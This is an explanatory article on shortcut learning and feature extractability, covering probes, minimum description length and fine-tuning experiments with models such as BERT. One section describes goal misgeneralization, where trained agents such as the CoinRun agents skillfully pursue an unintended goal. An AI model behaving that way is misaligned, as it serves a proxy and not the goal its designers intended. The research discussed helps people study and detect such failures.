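# How model size changes which of two equally predictive features a network learns

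## Two features that fit the same training data

Training examples rarely determine which rule a neural network learns. If two properties of the input always occur together in the training data, a network can base its answers on either one and score equally well. The choice affects its answers only on inputs that have one property without the other. Researchers study the harmful cases under the names "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation". Much of their evidence suggests that when two properties predict the label equally well, a network tends to learn the one that is easier to detect in the input. A property that a small network barely detects may be easy for a large one, so which property a network learns may depend on its size.

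Suppose a classifier must separate computer code from ordinary prose, and in the training set all the code is in Spanish (its comments and names, say) while all the prose is in English. The classifier could learn to detect either code or Spanish. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 study of many such pairs of features, reports that a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on Spanish code and English prose sorted new passages by language.

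### The grid of cases

Two yes-or-no properties divide inputs into four kinds. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) divided their data this way in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, and the same division fits the Spanish example.

| | Contains code | Contains no code |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Both features: Spanish code | Spurious only: Spanish prose |
| English | Intended only: English code | Neither: English prose |

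The training set contains only examples with both properties, labeled X, and examples with neither, labeled Y. A rule based on these two properties alone must also label the two remaining cases, in which an example has just one of the properties. The training set doesn't determine those two labels, so four different rules fit it perfectly.

| Rule for answering X | Spanish code | English prose | Spanish prose | English code |
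|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains code | X | Y | Y | X |
| It is in Spanish | X | Y | X | Y |
| It is both | X | Y | Y | Y |
| It is either | X | Y | X | X |

More data from the same two cells would not distinguish the rules, because they all give the same answers in the first two columns. They differ only in the last two columns, where the two features point to different answers. A conflict test uses inputs from those cells, and the model's answer shows which feature it follows.

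A full test needs both of the held-out cells. Spanish prose alone cannot distinguish the rule "it contains code" from "it is in Spanish and contains code", and English code alone cannot distinguish it from "it is in Spanish or contains code". In their experiments with English sentences, Lovering and colleagues found it hard to generate examples with only the intended feature and tested on the other three cells. On those cells, a network that required both features would give the same answers as one that had learned the intended feature.

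The intended feature is the property the designer wants the output to depend on, here the presence of code. The spurious feature accompanies it in training but may not do so later. The training data doesn't show which feature is intended, and a designer who wanted a language detector would swap the two names. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define it by failure on new data, others by the lack of a causal link to the label, and others by fragility under small deliberate changes to the input. Their own definition compares two features by a model's errors on pairs of inputs that agree on one feature and differ on the other. By this definition, a feature is a shortcut relative to another feature and for a particular model, so whether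 it counts as one could change as models grow.

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. In the Spanish example, both features have a predictivity of 1. A designer can lower the spurious feature's predictivity by adding counterexamples, which are training cases that have the spurious feature without the intended one, such as Spanish prose labelled Y. The counterexample rate, r, is the share of the training set that is counterexamples. The language rule gets only the counterexamples wrong, so its predictivity falls to 1 − r while the code rule's stays at 1. If two in every ten training cases are counterexamples, r is 0.2 and the language rule's predictivity is 0.8.

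When two features are equally predictive, which one a network learns depends on what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls availability. The more common term is extractability, meaning how little data and effort a given learner needs to read a feature from a given representation. In the paper's synthetic datasets, networks favoured the more available of two equally predictive features, and they favoured a less predictive feature if its advantage in availability was large enough. Researchers measure extractability in several ways, including minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. The ease gap is the difference in extractability between the intended and the spurious feature for one model, so two models can have different ease gaps on the same data.

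### Representing, extracting and using a feature

Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzle about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned it to classify whether one sentence implies another, and it labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two share all their words. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model was not using information that BERT contained.

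The most basic question is whether a model can represent a feature at all, which researchers test by training it on that feature alone. When Lovering and colleagues did this for 20 pairs of grammatical and superficial features, BERT learned the intended feature with over 99% accuracy every time. An older kind of network built on fixed word vectors did so for only 11 pairs, so it makes little sense to ask which feature that network prefers in the other nine. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared preferences only in models that had passed control tasks on each feature separately.

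A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that a feature is easy to learn. A probe may detect with high accuracy both that the word "dog" occurs in a sentence and that "dog" is the subject of "run", but the first takes far less data to learn. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) defines a feature's difficulty by the least complex network that can extract it. A single linear layer can extract the paper's easy feature but not its hard one, which requires computing an exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

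Whether a network uses a feature is a separate question, and probes are a poor guide to the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned an image model to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations for image patches containing the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but the same replacement did change the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a language model with 9 billion parameters. Of the internal features that a true-or-false probe weighted most heavily, only about 12% were also among those that most affected the model's own answer. Removing features that only the probe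 relied on changed 6% of answers, while removing equally large sets that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27%. A conflict test avoids this problem because it measures what the model does.

Training also changes how extractable features are. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly decodable, while shape was harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. Extractability is therefore more useful for predicting which feature a network will use if it is measured before fine-tuning, because later measurements partly reflect which feature the network learned to use.

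### The same ambiguity in an agent's goal

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and the two competing features become two competing goals. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

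An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw collection rate can mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This gap could come solely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

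Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguished this from a capability failure using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the terrain well but followed the partner, incurring repeated penalties. Shah and colleagues also added a condition to the earlier definition, requiring that the model still be able to achieve the intended goal, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. An agent that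 cannot perceive the coin fails this condition, even if it appears to run to the right with a purpose.

CoinRun levels also map onto the grid. When the coin is at the right end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" call for the same behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the unintended goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one, and distinguishing otherwise. The share of distinguishing levels in training, α, corresponds to the counterexample rate. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the unintended goal gets the best possible reward on non-distinguishing levels and falls short by at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible.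 If training stops within some margin ε of that best average, this agent counts as successfully trained whenever α is no larger than ε.

The theorem shows that such an agent can exist. Whether training produces it depends on which goal is easier to learn, and partly on luck. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

### What "size" can mean

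Strictly, model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer. Doubling the width of a fully connected network roughly quadruples the weights between its layers, while doubling the depth roughly doubles the total, so networks with equal parameter counts can have different shapes. Shape may affect which feature a network relies on. Hermann and colleagues varied depth and width separately on a fixed dataset and found that reliance on the more available feature grew with depth.

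People also call a model bigger when it has seen more data. Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data (the raw text a model trains on before fine-tuning) from 1 million to 1 billion words, and added a public model trained on about 30 billion. They also tried smaller networks on the smaller datasets to prevent overfitting, so parameters and data did not vary independently. The same is often true of public families of language models, which makes it hard to attribute a trend across such a family to any one of these quantities.

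### Two ways to misread a result

A difference in difficulty can easily be mistaken for a preference between goals. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made line objects vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

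That flaw explained only part of the result, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in a simplified maze without it. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel of an image, and an agent needs only one of them to find a yellow object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents mostly relied on one channel or the other, which makes "prefers colour to shape" a poor description of what the agents had learned. They also concluded that the choice of channel was arbitrary, because it could change with the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this case, its training levels.

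A large model may follow the intended feature more often than a small one without having a stronger preference for it. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples to learn to detect code and 10 to detect Spanish, while a large model needs 12 and 10. Trained on Spanish code and English prose, the small model follows language, and the large one sometimes follows content, the intended feature. Both models may tend to learn whichever feature is easier, and differ only in how much easier language is than content.

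Let g(N) be the ease gap for a model of size N, and let P(g, N) be the probability that a model of that size follows the intended feature when the gap is g. An experiment that trains models of several sizes on one dataset measures P(g(N), N), so the gap and the size change together. To show that size itself shifts the preference, an experimenter has to hold g fixed while varying N, which usually means giving different models different versions of the task.

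Passing a control task shows that a model can learn a feature, but not how easy that feature is to learn compared with its rival. Warstadt and colleagues found that models with little pretraining already represented grammatical features but still followed superficial ones, and concluded that further pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter. However, the same shift in behaviour could occur if more pretraining narrowed the difference in how easy the two features are to learn.

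## Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

A probe can read an easy feature and a hard one with equally high accuracy, as in the earlier "dog" example. Accuracy also depends on what the probe can learn by itself, so a high score may reveal little about the model.

### What accuracy leaves out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the probe's contribution from the model's. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they built a control task with the same words and tags, but drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. (Warstadt and colleagues used the term "control task" differently,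 for a check that a model can learn a feature at all.)

A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The latter could have relied much more on memorised words. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

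Selectivity can also change which of two representations ranks higher. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess parts of speech. The same problem could affect comparisons between models of different sizes. If a larger model made individual words easier to identify, probes for many grammatical features might become more accurate even though the model represented grammar no better.

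The control task assumes that a representation can't contain information about random labels. This is doubtful, because each random tag depends only on the word, and the representation does contain the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which questions the assumption, tested a method that reads a property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

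A control is more informative when it targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

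Even a well-chosen control compares scores at the end of training. It doesn't show how much data the probe needed to reach them.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with message length. Suppose a sender has representations and their labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and one with 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

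The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, and sending the probe's weights would take many bits. Prequential coding, also called online coding, avoids sending them because the sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels already sent.

1. The two sides agree on a probe design, a random seed, a training procedure and a list of points, t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, that divide the n examples into blocks.
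2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both sides train a probe on those labels. Because they follow the same procedure, they get the same probe.
4. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block and adds the cost to the total.
5. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

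The total is the prequential estimate of the minimum description length:

MDL = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the examples in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the total sent, so each measurement required ten probes.

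In the earlier example of Spanish and code, with invented numbers, an experimenter has 800 labels for each feature and ends the blocks at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Language, bits per label | Language, total bits | Code, bits per label | Code, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
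| 201–400 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All 800 | | | **138** | | **330** |

Suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels reads either feature with 99% accuracy. Accuracy then doesn't distinguish the two features, but the intended feature's labels take 192 more bits to encode, because its probe was still close to guessing after 100 labels. The relative extractability, MDL(spurious)/MDL(intended), is 138/330, or about 0.42. A value below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract.

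The examples for this measurement have to separate the two features. If the experimenter trained the code probe on Spanish code and English prose, the probe could get every label right by detecting Spanish, and code would appear as easy to extract as language. One solution is to hold the other feature constant by using Spanish code and Spanish prose to measure code, and Spanish prose and English prose to measure language. This requires Spanish prose, which the ambiguous training set doesn't contain.

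Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment and found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe scored 93.7% on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random tags, which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. Measured by minimum description length (MDL), the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while MDL ranked them correctly in all ten. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the random seed, while the MDL ranking was stable. A second kind of code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar totals of 163 and 267 kilobits.

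These results are good evidence that MDL can distinguish structure from memorisation. But telling real grammar from random tags is an easy test, and all ten probe designs were networks with one or two hidden layers. The ranking of two real features by ease of extraction could still depend on the kind of probe.

### Feature, representation and probe

An MDL value depends on the feature, the representation and the probe. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with networks trained to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. Every training image has a white patch, in the bottom left corner for even digits and in the bottom right for odd ones. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network that treats each pixel position separately, learns to use the patch's location and does badly when the test images have the patch in random places. A Deep Sets network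 processes pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to where the pieces came from, so it can't use the patch's location and isn't misled by the patch.

The pixels and labels are the same for both networks. If an experimenter measured the MDL of the patch's location, the perceptron would soon need few bits to transmit each label, while Deep Sets would still need about 1 bit. Murali and colleagues therefore define a feature's difficulty relative to a model and a dataset, and by this definition the patch is harmful to one network and benign for the other. Changing a model's size will rarely make a feature completely unreadable, but it can also change how many bits the model needs to transmit the labels using that feature.

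**Changing the feature.** With the representation and probe fixed, only the labels differ. On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, Voita and Titov needed 96 kilobits to encode the real parts of speech and 515 to encode the random tags. Both tasks had the same number of examples and the same tags, so the totals are comparable. Features with different numbers of labels need a common scale. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval models, divides the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the online code length. A higher ratio means the feature is easier to extract.

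The number of kilobits needed to encode the real parts of speech depends on the layer: 173 using ELMo's lowest layer, 96 using the next and 115 using the top one. Voita and Titov also compared the trained model with a copy in which they had randomised all weights above the lowest layer. In a separate part-of-speech task on the middle layer, accuracy was similar, at 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the copy, but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the copy.

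Choosing which layer to probe is harder when comparing models of different sizes, because they usually have different numbers of layers. An experimenter can compare final layers, layers at the same relative depth, or the best layer for each feature, and each choice may give a different ease gap. A linear probe is also a different learner in a small model and a large one, because its number of parameters depends on the width of the representation. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe has 769 parameters if the representation has 768 dimensions, and 4,097 if it has 4,096.

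The choice of probe affects the measured ease gap, because a linear probe can only use a feature that the model has already laid out along a direction in its activations. Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs. Given only those inputs, a linear probe would still need about 1 bit per label, while a small nonlinear probe could learn the rule from a few examples. With a linear probe, the ease gap would therefore largely reflect whether the pretrained model had already computed the exclusive-or. A nonlinear probe can do some of that computation itself.

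Fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the representation during the measurement. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use the same prequential calculation but update the language model itself after each batch. This is closer to what happens when a model adopts one of two features, but it takes more compute, and the result depends on the learning rate and other training settings. Later comparisons across language models show that probes and fine-tuning can rank features differently. A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to this setting, called in-context learning, isn't straightforward.

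Murali and colleagues also measure difficulty with prediction depth, which doesn't require varying the amount of training data. Prediction depth is the number of layers an image must pass through before simple classifiers on all later layers agree about its label. In an 18-layer network, it averaged 2.2 for a pair of handwritten digits and 6.8 for photographs of planes and cars. It works well for ranking features within one network, but its values aren't directly comparable between networks of different depths, because four layers are a larger share of a shallow network than of a deep one.

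### The amount of probe data

MDL also depends on the number of labels in the message. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plotted a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. Accuracy corresponds to one point on this curve, and MDL to the area under it up to the chosen number of examples. If two curves cross, increasing that number can reverse their MDL ranking.

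In their experiment with ELMo, the layer with the shorter code for parts of speech changed with the number of examples. With 461 examples, the lowest layer had a shorter code than the next one up, 885 nats against 1,009 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, the lowest layer had the longer code, 92,403 nats against 52,649. The lowest layer helps more at first but leads to a worse final probe. If small and large models have learning curves of different shapes, the size of the probe dataset could affect which of them seems to have the larger ease gap.

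A related problem arises when a probe never predicts a feature perfectly. Each new label adds to the MDL even after the probe has stopped improving, so the MDL grows without limit. With enough data, the total comes mostly from this remaining loss, so the ratio of two features' MDLs approaches the ratio of their final losses and depends little on how quickly the probe learned each feature.

Whitney and colleagues' alternative is surplus description length. The experimenter chooses a loss ε that counts as having learned the feature and adds up only the loss above that level:

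SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. Once the probe reaches ε, more data no longer changes the total. With ε set at 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 on ELMo's middle layer and 7,070 on its top layer, so the top layer was about 2.6 times as costly. By ordinary MDL on the full dataset, it was only about 1.2 times as costly. If a probe never reaches ε, the method reports a lower bound, as it did for ELMo's lowest layer. The researchers also propose a simpler measure, ε sample complexity, which is the number of examples a probe needs to reach ε.

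When comparing model sizes, ε should be the same in every model, but a small model may not reach it on the intended feature. That result still gives a lower bound on the number of bits needed. For example, if extracting the intended feature takes at least 5,000 bits and extracting the spurious one takes 1,000, the difference is at least 4,000 bits and the relative extractability is at most 0.2.

Donoway and colleagues replace the chosen threshold with the final model's loss on test data. Their excess description length (EDL) is

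EDL = MDL − n × (final test loss per label)

In the worked example, if the final probes have a loss of 0.02 bits per label on new data, that loss adds up to 16 bits for each feature, which leaves an EDL of 122 bits for language and 314 for code. EDL is easy to compute, but a low value is ambiguous. Random labels give an EDL of about zero, because a model learns nothing from them that applies to new examples. A feature that the model could already read perfectly would also give a value near zero. Anyone using EDL to measure ease would need to report the final loss as well.

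Donoway and colleagues also suggest dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters when comparing models of different sizes. This measures the information absorbed per parameter, not the ease gap. In full fine-tuning, a model with ten times as many parameters would appear to have a tenth of the gap even if the EDL for each feature were unchanged.

### Usable information and Bayesian evidence

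Ordinary information theory can't explain why one feature is easier than another. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, although only the decrypted text is of any use to most readers. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves on the label Y when given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is

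I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing can increase this quantity, as decryption does. Pretraining may also increase it by turning a distinction that is hard to read from raw text into one that a linear probe can use. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way may contain a lot of information about it but little that a simple predictor can use.

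*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the set V can consist of networks fine-tuned without any frozen weights instead of probes. In that case, moving to a larger model changes V itself.

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the set V, not on how many examples are needed to find it. In the worked example, if the final probes are as good as any in V, both features have about 0.98 bits of usable information per label. The measure would show that a probe can read both features, but it would not reflect the 192-bit difference in code length.

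A conditional version measures how much usable information one variable adds when the predictor already has another. On the ambiguous training set, code adds nothing once the predictor has the language, because language determines every label. The value becomes positive when the set includes counterexamples.

Bayesian probing also measures how hard a feature is to learn. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) scores each pairing of a representation and a probe by its evidence, which is the probability the probe gives to the observed labels, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. The evidence equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm is therefore a prequential code length in which each block is a single label and Bayesian updating replaces ordinary training.

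An exact calculation of the evidence depends on the prior, the range of weights considered plausible in advance, but not on the order of the examples or a random seed. For neural networks, the evidence usually has to be approximated. The method also selects the probe with the highest evidence for each representation, which isn't always the linear one. A comparison across sizes would therefore show how easy a feature is to extract with the most suitable probe for each model. Because the small and large models might have different probes, this would measure something different from a comparison with one fixed probe design.

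### Ratio or difference

An experimenter can compare the MDLs of two features by their difference or their ratio. The ease gap is the difference, MDL(intended) − MDL(spurious). Relative extractability is the ratio, MDL(spurious)/MDL(intended). *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) uses the ratio, following Lovering and colleagues. The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions as a model grows.

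| | MDL(spurious) | MDL(intended) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 bits | 400 bits | 300 bits | 0.25 |
| Large model | 20 bits | 100 bits | 80 bits | 0.20 |

Both features are easier for the large model to extract. The intended feature takes 100 bits, down from 400, and the spurious feature takes 20, down from 100. The difference between them has shrunk from 300 bits to 80, but the ratio has risen from 4 to 5, so the spurious feature's proportional advantage has grown.

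Using the ratio assumes that the relative size of the two MDLs matters, so if a larger model needed half as much information to learn each feature, the ratio would stay the same. This is suitable when the features compete during training and the network adopts whichever it learns first. If learning time is proportional to MDL, the small model is a quarter of the way to learning the intended feature when it has learned the spurious one, and the large model is a fifth of the way.

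A ratio also needs a meaningful zero, and the zero in prequential MDL is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the figures in the table leave out a first block of 20 labels, each sent using 1 bit. With that block included, the code lengths are 120 and 420 bits in the small model and 40 and 120 in the large one. The ratio now rises from 0.29 to 0.33 instead of falling, while the differences are still 300 and 80. The problem is worst when both features are very easy for a large model to extract, because the shared first block then makes up most of each total. Using the compression score from *MultiContrievers* doesn't solve this, because dividing one feature's score by the other's gives the same ratio when both features have the same number of examples and possible labels.

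The difference removes any bits that both features share, but it assumes that a bit matters equally in every model. That is reasonable if the experimenter wants to know how much evidence would offset the spurious feature's advantage. Suppose a learner picks the rule with the shortest total description, and each counterexample adds 5 bits to the spurious rule's total. It would take 60 counterexamples to cancel an advantage of 300 bits and 16 to cancel one of 80. For such a learner, the intended feature is closer to winning in the large model, despite the lower ratio. Neural networks may not weigh rules this way, and unequal leftover errors can distort both the difference and the ratio.

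Lovering et al. and Cruz et al. found that the ratio helps predict which feature a model uses after fine-tuning. They showed this mainly by comparing different pairs of features, and a measure that ranks pairs correctly within one model may not mean the same thing in a model ten times larger. A study across sizes should therefore report all four MDLs, measured with the same examples and blocks. If the ratio and the difference lead to different conclusions, as they do in the table, whether larger models "narrow the gap" depends on which one the researcher chose.

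## Supervised fine-tuning: does the easier feature win?

Lovering and colleagues predicted that whether a fine-tuned model uses the intended feature depends on how extractable that feature is relative to the spurious one and how many counterexamples the training set contains. The model should need few or no counterexamples if the intended feature is easier to extract, but it should keep following the spurious feature until counterexamples are common if the intended feature is much harder to extract. They tested this prediction first on artificial sequences and then on English sentences.

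### Sequences of numbers

In the artificial task, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time) with no pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, which the researchers paired with four intended features.

| Intended feature | MDL(intended), kilobits | MDL(spurious), kilobits | Relative extractability |
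|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers match | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

The training set started as 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Up to 50% of them were then replaced with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors at a counterexample rate of 0.1%, or 200 sequences. When it was the hardest feature, matching first and last numbers, the network kept mislabelling counterexamples even when they made up a large part of the training set.

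For the harder features, the networks also failed to reach high accuracy on sequences that had the intended feature without a 2. The counterexamples rule out relying on a 2 alone, but not requiring both a 2 and the intended feature.

The MDL values are rough. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any probe takes 200 kilobits, but two of the features have higher MDLs than that because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and predicted the next block badly. The task also has one ratio above 1 and three below 0.003, so it shows little about what happens in between, such as when the intended feature is twice as hard as the spurious one.

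### Grammar against surface cues

The English experiments cover some of that range. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM that used GloVe's fixed word vectors to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The intended feature was whether the sentence obeyed a grammatical rule. Of the 20 feature pairs, seven concerned agreement between subject and verb, and four concerned words such as "ever", which need a negation or something similar in the right position. The other nine concerned gaps, as in "I know what you recognized", which becomes ungrammatical if "that" replaces "what". The spurious features were surface cues such as particular words, sentence length, tense, or whether a noun was singular.

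In one pair, the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while "The student who was wrong ever resigned" has neither. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because its "not" is in a position where it can't license "ever".

Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then introduced counterexamples at rates of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For each feature pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score combines precision (the share of sentences labelled grammatical that are grammatical) and recall (the share of grammatical sentences that the model finds). The test set had 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 counterexamples, which had only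 the spurious feature. A model that followed the spurious feature alone would get every counterexample wrong and score about 0.67. A model that labelled all the other sentences correctly could pass with up to 20 errors on the counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues then ranked the 20 pairs by relative extractability and by the counterexample rate each required. A negative correlation between the two rankings would mean that pairs with an easier intended feature tend to need fewer counterexamples. They also tried each feature's MDL alone as a predictor of that rate.

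| Model | Ratio, MDL(spurious)/MDL(intended) | MDL(spurious) alone | MDL(intended) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The prediction held in all five models, though less clearly in the GloVe network, which could not learn nine of the intended features even in isolation. Without counterexamples, both features fit the training data equally well. In that case, the pretrained models learned the intended feature when it was much easier than the other, even though it was the grammatical one.

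In three of the four pretrained models, most of the predictive power came from the spurious feature. RoBERTa's correlation was −0.73 with the spurious feature's MDL alone and −0.74 with the ratio. One likely reason is that the chosen pairs varied less in how hard the intended feature was to extract. Within each model, the hardest intended feature took less than ten times as many bits as the easiest, while for spurious features the factor was about 15 or more. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models abandon a spurious feature sooner when it is hard to extract, but weaker evidence about the effect of making the intended feature easier. A larger model might change how hard each feature is to extract.

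Replacing the ratio with the difference changed no correlation by more than 0.07, so these data can't show which measure is better. The differences between models probably also mean little. When Lovering and colleagues replaced MDL with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation for T5 went from −0.67 to −0.81 and the correlation for BERT from −0.82 to −0.64. When they used the average F-score as the outcome instead of the lowest passing rate, the correlation was 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, which reverses their order. There were only 20 pairs, and they came from three kinds of grammatical rule, so they are not fully independent tests.

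### One fine-tuning run predicting another

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. How they measured extractability is a more specific problem. They computed each MDL by fine-tuning the whole model to detect the feature, rather than by training a small probe on a frozen model, so the predictor and the outcome both come from fine-tuning the same model on sentences from the same templates.

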